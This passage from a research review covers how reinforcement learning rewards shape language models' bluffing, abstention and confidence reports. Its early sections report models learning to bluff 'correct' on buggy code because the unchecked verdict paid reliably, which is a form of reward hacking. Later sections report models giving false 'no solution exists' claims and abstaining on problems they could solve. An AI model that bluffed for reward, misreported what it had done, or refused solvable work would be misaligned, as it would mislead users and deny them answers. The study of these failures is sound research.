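They gave small models a short Python function and asked whether it was correct. A model could answer "buggy" and supply an input on which the function fails. This paid r if a program confirmed the failure and nothing otherwise. Or the model could answer "correct", which paid b with no check. On a buggy function, "correct" is therefore a bluff that always pays. If the model's counterexamples work with probability p, an honest attempt is worth pr on average, so GRPO should favour bluffing when

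pr / b < 1.

One of their models, with 3 billion parameters, found valid counterexamples 73.5% of the time before this training, and a bluff paid 0.3. With r = 0.327, an honest attempt was worth

0.735 × 0.327 = 0.24,

which is less than 0.3 and gives a ratio of 0.8. In a group with four bluffs and four attempts, the average score would be 0.27. A bluff would be 0.03 above it, and an attempt would on average be 0.03 below. This difference is tiny, but it favours bluffing in every mixed group. The model had recognised 66% of the buggy functions before training. After 20 steps of training it recognised none.

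| r | pr/b | Buggy functions called buggy, lowest point | Same, at the end | Correct functions called correct, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 66% | 80% |
| 0.327 | 0.80 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.388 | 0.95 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.510 | 1.25 | 0% | 39% | 97% |
| 0.817 | 2.00 | 50% | 74% | 79% |
| 1.225 | 3.00 | 87% | 93% | 45% |

Larger rewards for counterexamples kept the model's bug reports accurate until the rewards became too large. When the reward ratio was 3, the model reported bugs in more than half of the functions that had none.

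#### Why the threshold moves

The table also shows that 1 is not a sharp dividing line. With a ratio of 1.25, honesty first collapsed and was still recovering when training ended. Bottman and Oblomkov trace this to the functions that really are correct. On those, "correct" is the right answer, and learning to say it there makes the model say it on buggy functions too. They write the full condition for a training step to increase honesty as

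pr / b > 1 + κ,

where κ is the strength of this pull, and p now counts mainly the problems on which the model still gives both verdicts. The pull starts out large and fades once the model consistently gets the correct functions right. When the researchers trained on buggy functions alone, the early collapse didn't happen. But with nothing pulling the other way, the model was calling every correct function buggy within 30 steps.

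The success rate p also changes during training, which can save a run that starts below the threshold. A checker rewards only valid attempts, so the attempts improve even as bluffs replace them. Honesty recovers if pr/b rises above 1 before the attempts disappear, which is the race the title refers to.

This was clearest on logic problems, in which a 3-billion-parameter model had to decide whether a conclusion followed from some facts and rules. With a ratio of 0.95, honesty fell in all four runs, to 6% in one of them, and then recovered to between 68% and 85%. Meanwhile, the model's success rate had risen from 77% to about 86%, which raised the ratio to about 1.06.

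A control experiment tested whether improvement was the reason. It replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest attempts at random, as often as the original model would have succeeded. The average reward was the same at the start, but getting better did not increase it. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, five of the runs with the checker stayed honest or recovered, while all nine with the lottery collapsed.

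A collapse can be permanent because GRPO can favour one verdict over the other only when a group of responses contains both. If a model gives the honest verdict with probability h, the push towards the higher-reward verdict is proportional to h(1 − h), so it is about 25 times weaker at h = 1% than at h = 50%.

#### Abstaining on school mathematics

The same reasoning applies to abstention, except that "I don't know" is now the safe response. Bottman and Oblomkov trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K, with 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer. The model was right 70.1% of the time when it answered, so answering everything and abstaining on everything should pay the same when

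λ = 0.701 / 0.299 = 2.34.

| Error penalty λ | Problems abstained on after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| 0.59 | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.88 | 3% |
| 2.93 | 6% |
| 9.38 | at least 99% (both runs) |

Before this training, the model abstained 2% of the time. With λ = 2.93, it kept answering even though the penalty was above the threshold, because its accuracy improved enough during training to make answering worthwhile.

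The model mostly learned to treat all problems alike, when ideally it would have answered those it could probably solve and abstained on the rest. Under the mild penalties, it answered most of the problems it was likely to get wrong. Under the harshest penalty, it abstained even on problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training. Only the run with λ = 2.93 was somewhat selective, abstaining on 11% of the problems the model had originally solved at most five times in eight and on 1% of the others.

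So a reward can control how often a model answers without teaching it when to answer. The evidence comes from one small model and short training runs, and a larger model might learn to be more selective.

#### What the models still represent

Bottman and Oblomkov also checked, on the easier of two levels of logic problem, whether collapsed models had lost the distinction between conclusions that follow and conclusions that don't. They fitted a linear probe before reinforcement learning and left it unchanged. In ten collapsed models, the probe still separated the two kinds of conclusion with an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.99.

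The scores had shifted, though, so with its original cut-off the probe now labelled 55% to 98% of the false conclusions as true, much as the models did. Training had apparently changed the models' threshold for answering "this follows" but not the underlying distinction. A probe can pick up information that a model doesn't use, but these models had used the distinction before training, and some others that started bluffing later went back to answering honestly.

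Supervised fine-tuning may have a similar effect. According to Bottman and Oblomkov, *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2026) showed that fine-tuning damaged models' ability to say "I don't know", while probes could still tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

All of these experiments used models with fewer than 4 billion parameters, and most settings were run only once or twice. The researchers also chose to reward unproven claims that they could have checked. But developers can create such rewards by accident, as Anthropic did with the training tasks that rewarded guessing login details.

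### What incentives leave unexplained

Models trained with the same reward can still behave differently. Guan and colleagues also trained both of their Qwen3 models with a reward of 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, which should favour giving up on hopeless puzzles. The 14B model's futile rate fell from 79% to 23%, but the 8B model's rose to 99%, as it had when abstentions and errors scored the same. Giving the 8B model half a point for every abstention lowered its rate only to 98%.

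The researchers argue that models abstain too rarely during training for GRPO to reinforce abstention, but their own figures don't fit this explanation well. Before training, the 8B model abstained on 14% of its responses, more often than the 14B model did. If it had abstained evenly across the puzzles, about nine in ten groups of responses would have contained an abstention. The model may have abstained mostly on a few puzzles, or worded its abstentions in ways the scoring program didn't recognise and so marked as wrong.

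Shi and colleagues found a similar split. They replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones on which abstaining earned the point. Three of their four models then abstained on 79% to 85% of the unanswerable word problems, but Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B abstained on 4%. It learned to abstain only when the share of unanswerable problems rose to 30%. It was the smallest of the four models and the only one specialised in mathematics, and either difference could be the reason.

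Reinforcement learning doesn't always make calibration worse. Tu and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, the Instruct model from the same family. R1 left 81 factual questions unattempted and V3 left 480, as the incentive account predicts. But on the questions both attempted, R1 was more accurate (35% versus 28%) and had a lower calibration error (32 points versus 50).

A reward for guessing also doesn't explain why models overestimate their chances when asked. Right-or-wrong scoring gives a model a reason to answer when its chance of success is 20%, but no reason to report that chance as 80%. In ordinary RLVR, the model's estimate doesn't affect its score. The inflated estimates that Barkan and colleagues found on programming tasks must have another source. One possible source is reward models that score confident wording higher. Another is that models estimate their chances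 on hard tasks from their success on easier ones.

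## Can models be trained or prompted to stop at their limits?

Changing the rewards used in training can teach small open-weight models to stop rather than keep guessing. The best training methods remove most wrong answers and keep nearly all correct ones, at least on the kind of task the model trained on. Results on other tasks are weaker, and prompts alone have achieved much less.

Telling a model the penalty for a wrong answer has little effect on how often it abstains. *Honesty over Accuracy* tested 11 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, by telling them that a wrong answer would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points and that abstaining would lose none. At a penalty of 100, answering is better than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above 99%. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of the questions and got more than 10% wrong, whatever the penalty.

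### Turning failures into abstentions

Guan and colleagues developed a training method called CaRL (capability-aligned reinforcement learning). Each round has four steps:

1. The model makes 16 attempts at each Countdown puzzle in a batch.
2. A program gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer.
3. The researchers copy each wrong attempt and turn the copy into an abstention. They keep the reasoning but replace the final answer with an apology for not solving the puzzle, and the model adds a short summary of what it tried. The copy scores 0 and joins the batch alongside the original.
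4. GRPO compares the scores and makes the better responses more likely.

The rewritten copies let the model learn even from a group in which all 16 attempts are wrong. With 16 copies added, the average score is −0.5, so each abstention has an advantage of +0.5 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.5.

The copies don't encourage the model to abstain on everything. If a group starts with *c* correct answers, *w* wrong ones and no abstentions, then after the rewriting an abstention has an advantage of

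(*w* − *c*) / (*c* + 2*w*).

This is positive only if wrong answers outnumber correct ones. It is +0.29 with 12 wrong answers and 4 correct ones, and −0.4 with 4 wrong and 12 correct. The training therefore pushes the model to abstain on puzzles it usually fails and to answer those it usually solves.

They trained two models on Countdown and also tested them on Sudoku, which was not part of the training.

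| Before → after CaRL | Correct | Abstained | Futile rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Countdown | 59.7% → 61.0% | 13.9% → 37.2% | 65.5% → 7.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, Countdown | 63.3% → 67.3% | 7.9% → 32.5% | 78.6% → 1.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, Sudoku | 46.9% → 46.3% | 10.6% → 36.6% | 89.4% → 43.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, Sudoku | 50.8% → 44.9% | 18.6% → 38.9% | 80.5% → 36.0% |

On Countdown, the 8B model's wrong or unfinished answers fell from 26% of responses to about 2%, and it solved slightly more puzzles than before. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised its accuracy more, to 64.1%, so the caution may have reduced correct answers by about three per 100 puzzles.

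The downside was clearer for the 14B model on Sudoku. For every 100 puzzles, it gave about 14 fewer wrong answers but also 6 fewer correct ones. This is worthwhile if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about 0.4 times the benefit of a correct one. Guan and colleagues don't report how often the trained models abstained on puzzles they could usually solve, so the fall in accuracy is the best available sign of needless abstention.

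Some of the caution carried over to other subjects. On the GPQA science exam, the 8B model went from never abstaining to abstaining on about 19% of questions. Its wrong answers fell from 40% to 23%, while its correct answers fell by only 1.5 points. On the AIME mathematics competition, it abstained on about 8% of problems, and its accuracy fell by less than a point. It used 25% fewer tokens on GPQA and 16% fewer on AIME.

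Supervised fine-tuning transferred far worse. When Guan and colleagues fine-tuned the same two models on a fixed set of correct solutions and abstentions, the futile rates on Countdown fell to 17% and 15%. But both models abstained on more than 90% of Sudoku puzzles and solved none. Sudoku takes much longer to reason through than Countdown, so the models may have learned to give up whenever a solution didn't come quickly.

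Guan and colleagues attribute the difference to reinforcement learning, which they say gives models a real sense of their capability, while fine-tuning teaches them a pattern. But the fine-tuning also used a learning rate 80 times as high, which could have damaged the models by itself. A fair comparison would also test fine-tuning at a lower learning rate.

### "I could not" and "it cannot be done"

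The example that Guan and colleagues chose to show off CaRL has a flaw. The puzzle was to make 151 from 99, 68, 52, 37, 65, 8, 90 and 44. The trained model offered an expression worth 89 as its closest attempt, apologised, and reported that "no valid arithmetic expression using all the numbers" had produced 151. But the puzzle has a solution, which the researchers print above the model's response:

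65 + 90 + (44 − 8 × (52 + 37)) ÷ (99 + 68) = 151.

They describe 89 as the closest achievable value, which is also wrong. Adding all the numbers except 65 and 90, then subtracting those two, gives 153.

The model's sentence could mean that none of its attempts worked, which is true, or that no expression works, which is false. A claim that no solution exists needs a proof or a complete search. A user who believes that claim will stop looking, while one who knows only that the model failed might try a stronger model or write a program.

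CaRL's reward can't train a model to make this distinction, because the scoring program recognises an abstention by set phrases and gives it 0 points, whatever explanation follows. Developers could instead treat a claim of impossibility as an answer, so that it scores −1 if a solution exists.

### Choosing the penalty

CaRL penalises a wrong answer as much as it rewards a correct one. *Honesty over Accuracy* instead uses the error-penalty scheme as the reward and trains a separate model for each value of λ, a method it calls Reinforced Hesitation.

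The researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B in this way on hard problems from the MATH collection.

| Penalty in training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 89% | about 0% | 11.4% |
| λ = 1 | 88% | 6% | 6.3% |
| λ = 10 | 63% | 34% | 2.8% |

Raising λ from 0 to 1 removes about five wrong answers for each correct one lost, but raising it from 1 to 10 loses about seven correct answers for each wrong one removed. The second increase makes sense for someone to whom a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as a correct answer does good, but it is a very poor choice for someone who can easily check the work. The λ = 0 model's results on the same problems showed that the λ = 10 model often abstained on problems it could have solved.

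Harsh penalties can also make training unstable. In a parallel experiment, a smaller model had to work out which inhabitants of an island always lie and which always tell the truth. With λ = 10, it abstained on 97% of the easier puzzles partway through training, but its abstention rate later fell to about 10%. With λ = 20, it ended up abstaining on everything.

A model that abstains on a puzzle can often solve it on another try. When the researchers gave the λ = 1 model up to 64 tries at each puzzle, stopping once it answered instead of abstaining, its share of correct answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%. About 19 abstentions per 100 puzzles became 15 correct answers and 4 wrong ones. The original abstentions weren't necessarily mistakes, because the model can fail on one run at a puzzle it solves on another.

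Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, kept the penalty for errors at one point and varied the reward for abstaining. On multiple-choice medical questions, Qwen3-4B received 0.3 points for each abstention, so answering scored better on average than abstaining only when the chance of success was above 65%. Its wrong answers fell from 27% to 10%, but its correct answers also fell, from 65% to 48%. A smaller model with the same reward abstained on every question. The tests had only about 100 questions each, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

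On open-ended mathematics, the smaller model almost never abstained, before or after reinforcement learning. Jha and colleagues got it to abstain by fine-tuning it before reinforcement learning on examples in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know". They say this halved the wrong answers and lowered accuracy by about 10 points, compared with the untrained model. Compared with reinforcement learning alone, the model gave 8 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions and 31 fewer correct ones.

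### One model for every user

Training a separate model for each penalty is impractical if users need different levels of reliability, so a developer would prefer a single model that adjusts to the level each user states. *Honesty over Accuracy* tests this approach by stating the penalty, λ, in the prompt. Abstention rose with the penalty, but only by 8 points over the full range, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models.

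He, He and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*. The user's prompt sets a target *p*, such as 90%, and the model should answer only if its chance of being right is above *p*. The basic reward is the error-penalty scheme with λ set to *p*/(1 − *p*), as Kalai and colleagues had proposed.

He and colleagues trace an earlier failure of this reward to the way standard GRPO divides each advantage by the spread of the scores. In a group where half of the responses are wrong and half are abstentions, a wrong answer scores −1 at a target of 50%, so the advantages before the division are −0.5 and +0.5. At a target of 90%, a wrong answer scores −9 and the advantages are −4.5 and +4.5. Dividing by the spread turns both pairs into −1 and +1, so the model gets the same training signal at either target and isn't trained to treat them differently.

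Their method skips the division, but the penalty then grows without limit as the target approaches 100%, and a few responses at high targets can outweigh the rest. The researchers therefore multiply all three rewards by (1 − *p*)^*b*, raising *b* gradually from 0 to 1 during training. By the end, a correct answer earns 1 − *p* and a wrong one loses *p*. The threshold for answering is still *p*, because scaling every reward by the same factor doesn't change which option is better.

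A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way abstained on about 19% of questions at a target of 10% and 49% at a target of 90%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. If these averages weight every question equally, the stricter target removed about 16 wrong answers and 14 correct ones per 100 questions. When the target was zero and the model had to answer, it was about as accurate as a model trained normally.

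The division can't explain every earlier failure. *Honesty over Accuracy* used a version of GRPO without it, at least for the island puzzles, so the weak response to stated penalties there may have had another cause.

The new method also failed badly on SimpleQA, the set of difficult factual questions. When the 4B model answered, its accuracy was on average 38 points below the user's target, across targets from 0% to 90%. A model that answered everything and got 5% right would have fallen short by about 40 points. The trained model abstained much more often than an ordinary one, but it was poor at distinguishing right from wrong among the answers it still gave.

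### Tracking what the model knows

A fixed reward can make a model abstain too little or too much. Guan and colleagues trained an 8B model with 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Without the rewritten copies in training, the model almost stopped abstaining. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) used the same reward on factual questions, and Llama 3.1 8B went from abstaining on 6% of them to 54%. With small batches, it abstained on every question.

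Early in training, many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions, and the abstentions always score higher in these groups. The model therefore learns to abstain before it has learned to recall the answers it could give. Gao and colleagues call this the abstention trap.

The KARL method changes the reward according to whether any answer in a sampled group is correct. If at least one is correct, correct answers earn 1, while errors and abstentions lose 1. If none is correct, abstentions earn 1 and errors lose 1. In the first stage of training, half of the questions use a plain reward for correct answers, so that the model keeps trying. The second stage uses the changing reward for every question.

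Mixing the two rewards in the first stage was essential. When the researchers used only the plain reward in that stage, the model stopped abstaining altogether. The second stage then had no abstentions to reinforce, so the model never started abstaining again.

The table compares Llama's results on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google. The last three columns give the score per 100 questions at different error penalties.

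| Training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | 38.7 | −16.6 | −127.2 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 56.3% | 0% | 43.7% | **56.3** | 12.6 | −74.8 |
| Fixed reward (1, 0, −1) | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 34.9 | 23.4 | **0.4** |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 42.7 | **26.0** | −7.4 |

KARL is the best of the four when λ is between about 0.5 and 1.5. The model that always answers is better below that range, and the fixed reward is better above it. Gao and colleagues rank the methods by a reliability score taken from earlier work. KARL ranks first by this score on all four factual and science datasets for Llama and on three of the four for Qwen2.5-7B, but no single score can rank the methods for users who weigh wrong answers differently.

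KARL's reward also has a lenient threshold built into it. It treats a question as answerable if even one attempt in the group succeeds. Suppose a group has eight responses, and the other seven all attempt the question, each with a chance *p* of being right. An abstention then has the higher expected reward only if

(1 − *p*)⁷ > *p*,

which means that *p* must be below about 20%. The model learns to answer questions it will get wrong three times in four, as if λ were 0.25. Larger groups lower the threshold further. This helps to explain why KARL keeps more correct answers than the fixed reward and also leaves more wrong ones.

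### Rewarding accurate confidence

Instead of deciding for the user, a model could answer and give an accurate probability that it is right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to do this by subtracting a Brier penalty from the usual reward. If *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence, then

reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)².

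A wrong answer given with 100% confidence scores −1, while the same answer with 10% confidence scores −0.01. If the answer's true chance of being right is *p*, the expected reward works out as

*p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

The second term is zero when the stated confidence equals the true chance. The first term is larger for better answers, so the model can't gain by deliberately giving a wrong answer and admitting it is wrong, which would score 0.

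| Training and test | Accuracy, ordinary reward | Accuracy, with confidence reward | Calibration error, ordinary (points) | Calibration error, with confidence reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, same task | 63.0% | 62.1% | 37 | 3 |
| HotpotQA, other tasks | 53.9% | 56.2% | 46 | 21 |
| Mathematics, same task | 72.9% | 72.7% | 26 | 10 |
| Mathematics, other tasks | 52.5% | 50.9% | 49 | 25 |

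HotpotQA questions require facts from two paragraphs, and the researchers often removed one or both so that the model would have good reason to be unsure. Both calibration and discrimination improved. The AUROC on HotpotQA rose from 0.50 to 0.69, which would not have happened if the model had simply lowered all its estimates.

Asking the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty before giving a number reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only slightly, from 37 points to 34. Most of the improvement came from the reward. A short round of fine-tuning on written analyses of uncertainty further improved calibration in mathematics, but the model's accuracy on other tasks was 44%, compared with 51% without the fine-tuning.

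With this approach the model always answers, so needless abstentions arise only when someone sets a confidence cut-off and discards every answer below it. He et al. compared such a cut-off with their own method. The cut-off gave a higher overall score with a 4B model and a lower one with a 30B model, so neither approach is clearly better. The confidence-trained model they tested gave its estimates only in steps of ten percentage points, so cut-offs of 91% and 99% would discard the same answers.

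### Stopping before the answer

Developers can also leave the model unchanged and add a monitor that intervenes. Zhang and colleagues tested two monitors based on the signals of failure described earlier. One counts doubtful and confident phrases as the model reasons. When doubtful phrases dominate, it stops the model and prompts it for a short outline of a possible approach instead. The other examines the model's internal activity before reasoning begins. If failure looks likely, it starts the response with a statement that the question is beyond the model, and the model continues from there.

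With responses limited to 4,096 tokens, the better monitor for each model cut the tokens used on failed questions by 63% to 94%, and the worse one cut them by 17% to 80%. Accuracy fell by at most about three points and usually by less than one. For gpt-oss-20b, the monitors made the model abstain on at least 99% of the questions it had got wrong and at most 1.2% of those it had got right.

When a prompt invited the models to say they could not solve a problem, none of them abstained. When asked whether its finished answer was correct, gpt-oss-20b caught 46% of its errors but also rejected 57% of its correct answers.

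The near-perfect results need replication, since there were only about 120 competition problems and they varied widely in difficulty. The results for gpt-oss-20b are also hard to reconcile with another of the researchers' tests, in which the phrases separated its solved and unsolved questions only 85% of the time. Many commercial models hide their full reasoning and internal activity, so an outside user couldn't run either monitor on them.

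Most other early-stopping methods instead end the reasoning when the model seems to have found its answer. This saves effort on easy problems but can cause trouble on hard ones. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) tested two common rules across five models and five benchmarks. Stopping once confidence in a trial answer passed 95% gave a wrong answer 44% of the time, and stopping after three identical trial answers in a row gave a wrong answer 64% of the time.

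*Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics* (2026) tracks how a model's confidence changes as it reasons, which uses more information than a single measurement. The method still needs a threshold for stopping, and changing that threshold trades accuracy against computation.

No method of this kind works well everywhere. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey that also reran existing methods on five models, found that useful signals differ between subjects. On factual questions, Qwen3.5-4B scored about 46% with two of the methods, but 52% when it answered directly, which also took fewer tokens. Inserting the marker that ends the reasoning doesn't always work, and in nearly half of the early exits, the same model's output showed signs that it was still reasoning. The survey also found that an ideal stopping rule, chosen with hindsight, would be more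 accurate than full reasoning and use fewer tokens, so better signals could help a lot.

### Asking for bugs

The most useful prompt so far comes from Kaddour and colleagues, who told models to search a finished software repair for bugs before estimating whether it would work. Calibration error fell from 42 points to 30 for GPT-5.2-Codex, from 37 to 24 for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 66 to 53 for Gemini 3 Pro.

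In one case, a failed repair was meant to make a library website show an extra identifier for each book. The ordinary reviewer saw a neat one-line addition and gave it an 85% chance of success. The reviewer looking for bugs followed the code further, found that a later step would drop the identifier, and gave it 25%.

Lower confidence estimates will improve calibration on hard tasks even if the reviewer gets no better at telling repairs that work from repairs that don't. To check for this, Kaddour and colleagues compared how much the new prompt lowered confidence in each group.

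| Model | Drop on working repairs (points) | Drop on failed repairs (points) | p-value | AUROC, ordinary → bug-finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 | 12 | 0.70 | 0.58 → 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 | 18 | 0.18 | 0.51 → 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 16 | 0.09 | 0.55 → 0.64 |

(The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the prompt really had the same effect on both groups.)

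For GPT, the prompt lowered confidence almost equally in good and bad repairs. A simple statistical correction did much better, cutting GPT's calibration error to 1 point by rescaling its ordinary estimates to fit actual results. The correction needs a record of past successes and failures, which a team starting a new kind of project may not have.

Claude's and Gemini's confidence fell more for failed repairs than for successful ones, as it should if they were finding real bugs. With only 100 tasks, though, neither difference is statistically significant. The extra scrutiny also cost more, at $0.52 per repair instead of $0.23. All three models were still overconfident by 20 to 40 points.

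### When the boundary moves

A model learns when to abstain under particular conditions, and those conditions change. Qwen3-8B learned to give up on Countdown puzzles that it couldn't solve by reasoning in words. If a developer later let it write and run programs, it could search for solutions systematically and would no longer need to give up on many of those puzzles.

The boundary also moves during training. *R-Tuning*, an older method that Gao and colleagues used for comparison, labels questions in advance by whether the model seems sure of its answers, then fine-tunes it to say "I don't know" to those it seems unsure about. KARL instead checks the model's current answers throughout training. But these checks stop when training ends, so a new tool or a larger reasoning budget would call for retraining or at least new tests.

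*R-Tuning* also shows that abstention can transfer badly. After training on Natural Questions, Llama abstained on 88% of the questions in ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test on which it had originally scored 82%. KARL scored 80% on the same test, with 9% abstentions. On BIG-Bench Hard, a mixed set of reasoning problems, KARL lowered Llama's accuracy by about two points, while the fixed reward lowered it by 11.

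Users' needs are also hard to determine in advance. The same person may want a guess when brainstorming and near-certainty when checking a drug dose. With the targets from He and colleagues, users can ask for either, but only if they think to state one, and somebody has to choose the default for everyone else.

All of these training experiments used puzzles, mathematics or short questions, on which a response is correct, wrong or an abstention. Long tasks often end in partial success. An agent that completes six parts of an eight-part repair and reports exactly which two are missing is more useful than one that abstains, but a reward with three outcomes has no category for this result. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their reward is poorly suited to long or open-ended work. In CaRL, the model is asked to summarise its progress when it gives up, but the reward does not depend on whether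 the summary is true.
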